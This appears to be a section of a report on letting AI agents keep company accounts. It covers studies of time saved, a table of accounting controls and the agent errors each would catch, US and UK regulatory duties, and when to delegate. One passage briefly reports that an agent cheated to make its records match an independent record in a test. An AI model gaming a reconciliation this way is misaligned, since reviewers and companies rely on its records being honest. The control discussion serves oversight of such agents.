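The difference between time saved now and the full cost may help explain why two studies disagree about whether experienced workers gain more from AI. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that less experienced workers save more time across many occupations, with a gap of about two percentage points between workers 20 years apart in experience. Choi and Xie found larger gains for experienced accountants. Beginners may save more time because they are slower without AI, but they would also appear to save more if they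 accepted its answers without checking them.

Some evidence suggests that people check AI drafts lightly. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants tested AI systems for problems and could use another AI to draft their reports. They submitted 150 of the 160 reports without editing. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes, but one participant said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The participants weren't accountants signing off on accounts, so the result may not apply to professional review.

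### Controls and the errors they catch

Companies used controls to limit accounting errors long before AI, and most of these controls also work on agents. The table applies five of them to failures from the benchmarks described earlier.

| Control | Failure it would catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A different person approves each entry | The $15,000 donation, if the approver asks to see the donor's permission | The law firm's $23,500, because the agent proposed no entry for it |
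| Limits on posting and payment | New funding requests while another is pending, if the software blocks them | A request for $18 instead of $18 million |
| A trail from each figure to its evidence | Transactions invented to match a bank statement | The three tenancies left off a list |
| Reconciliation with an independent record | Customer payments recorded twice | Hosting recorded as office software |
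| Passing unclear cases to a person | An expired tax certificate, if the agent notices it | The $15,000 donation, because the agent thought it had permission |

A second agent is a weak substitute for a human approver, because different models made some of the same mistakes in APEX-Accounting. The approver also needs to see the invoice or contract itself, because if the agent misunderstood it, the agent's summary will usually repeat the error.

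Dollar limits work best when they apply to totals as well as single entries. If an agent may post any entry below $1,000 without approval, it could post 500 entries of $900 each, or $450,000 in all. A daily cap of $10,000 would stop it after 11 entries. Payments need the tightest limits because they are the hardest to reverse.

An audit trail is only useful if its links are right, and in FinBalance, Gemini 3 Flash's links were often wrong. Software can check that a linked invoice exists and that its amount matches, but when two suppliers charge the same price, a person may still have to decide whether it is the right invoice.

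An agent can cheat to make its records match an independent record, as happened in Penrose's test, so a reviewer should look at the entries that made the two agree. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the independent record.

How well escalation (passing unclear cases to a person) works depends on how carefully that person reviews them. The accountants in Choi and Xie's study often accepted suggestions that the software had marked as uncertain. A company could require the reviewer to name the document that settled the question before the software posts the entry.

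Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because most of these controls examine something the agent has produced. If the agent forgets December's electricity accrual, reviewers have no entry to approve and no figure to trace. The bank statement won't reveal the omission either, because the company hasn't paid the bill. A list of the costs the company expects each month would show that the accrual is missing. The law firm could use a list of every contract that makes costs recoverable in the same way.

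### Who is responsible for the accounts

A company remains responsible for its accounts even when an agent prepares them. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual and quarterly reports. Management must also report each year on whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. The act makes no exception for records that software prepares.

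The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces these duties, but its staff have so far avoided detailed rules on AI and have instead described what they expect in public remarks. In June 2026, Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said AI was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance. Thomson Reuters reports that Dusza pointed companies to the SEC's existing guidance on internal controls and to a framework from COSO, a committee of accounting and auditing organisations. A year earlier, another SEC official said companies and auditors would need to assess the risks of AI and be able to retrace its steps, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025).

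COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI groups the risks by what the AI does, such as extracting data or reconciling records, and links them to the 17 principles in COSO's general framework (Deloitte, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*). The guidance is voluntary, but it may influence what auditors ask to see, because management has to judge its controls against a recognised framework and companies use COSO's most.

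Crowe's *AI for ICFR* distinguishes between using AI as a productivity aid and relying on its output as part of a control. Suppose an agent drafts a bank reconciliation and an accountant then compares every difference with the bank statement. The accountant's check is the control, and the agent only saves time. If the company drops that check and relies on the agent's reconciliation instead, it needs evidence that the agent does the job reliably. It also needs to test the agent again when the underlying model changes.

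Outside auditors have their own duties under the binding standards that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets for audits of US public companies. An amendment adopted in 2024 to AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company gives them in electronic form. This could include a bank statement that an agent has downloaded and converted into a spreadsheet. The PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* gives examples of how to evaluate such information, but it states that it isn't a rule and that the board hasn't approved it.

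The PCAOB has no rule specifically for AI, according to Fieldguide, which sells audit software, but its existing standards still apply to work done with AI. The board may eventually write such a rule. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that when the board asked the public in 2026 what its priorities should be, dozens of replies put AI near the top.

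Other regulators have taken a similar approach. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded its members in June 2024 that its existing binding rules apply when they use generative AI. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. Neither document deals specifically with agents that keep a company's books.

### Delegating now or waiting

The case for delegating is now strongest for simple work that a person can check quickly. In Choi and Xie's pilot, AI made accountants faster and more accurate at sorting transactions. Claude Opus 5 also did better than junior accountants on Mercor's simplified tasks. Even with a 30% rework rate, an agent saves time if the reviewer finds the errors. Companies also seem satisfied so far. In KPMG's *The Decision Advantage*, 71% said AI was meeting or exceeding the returns they expected in finance, although only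 23% said it was exceeding them. Both figures are self-reported.

The case for waiting is strongest for long tasks that require judgement. The best models rarely solve the same APEX-Accounting task on every attempt, so one good month is weak evidence that the next will be good. Their remaining errors are mostly in reasoning, and a reviewer may have to read the original contracts to find them, which makes the review longer and increases the chance of missing something. The calculation depends most on how many of an agent's errors accountants find during a monthly close, which no study has yet measured.

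Many companies lack the records to tell whether an AI agent saves them time. KPMG (2026) found that only 42% were fully ready for an auditor to examine their AI-enabled finance processes, and only 29% tracked where their use of AI fails. A company that doesn't track failures can't tell whether its rework rate is 30% or 70%.
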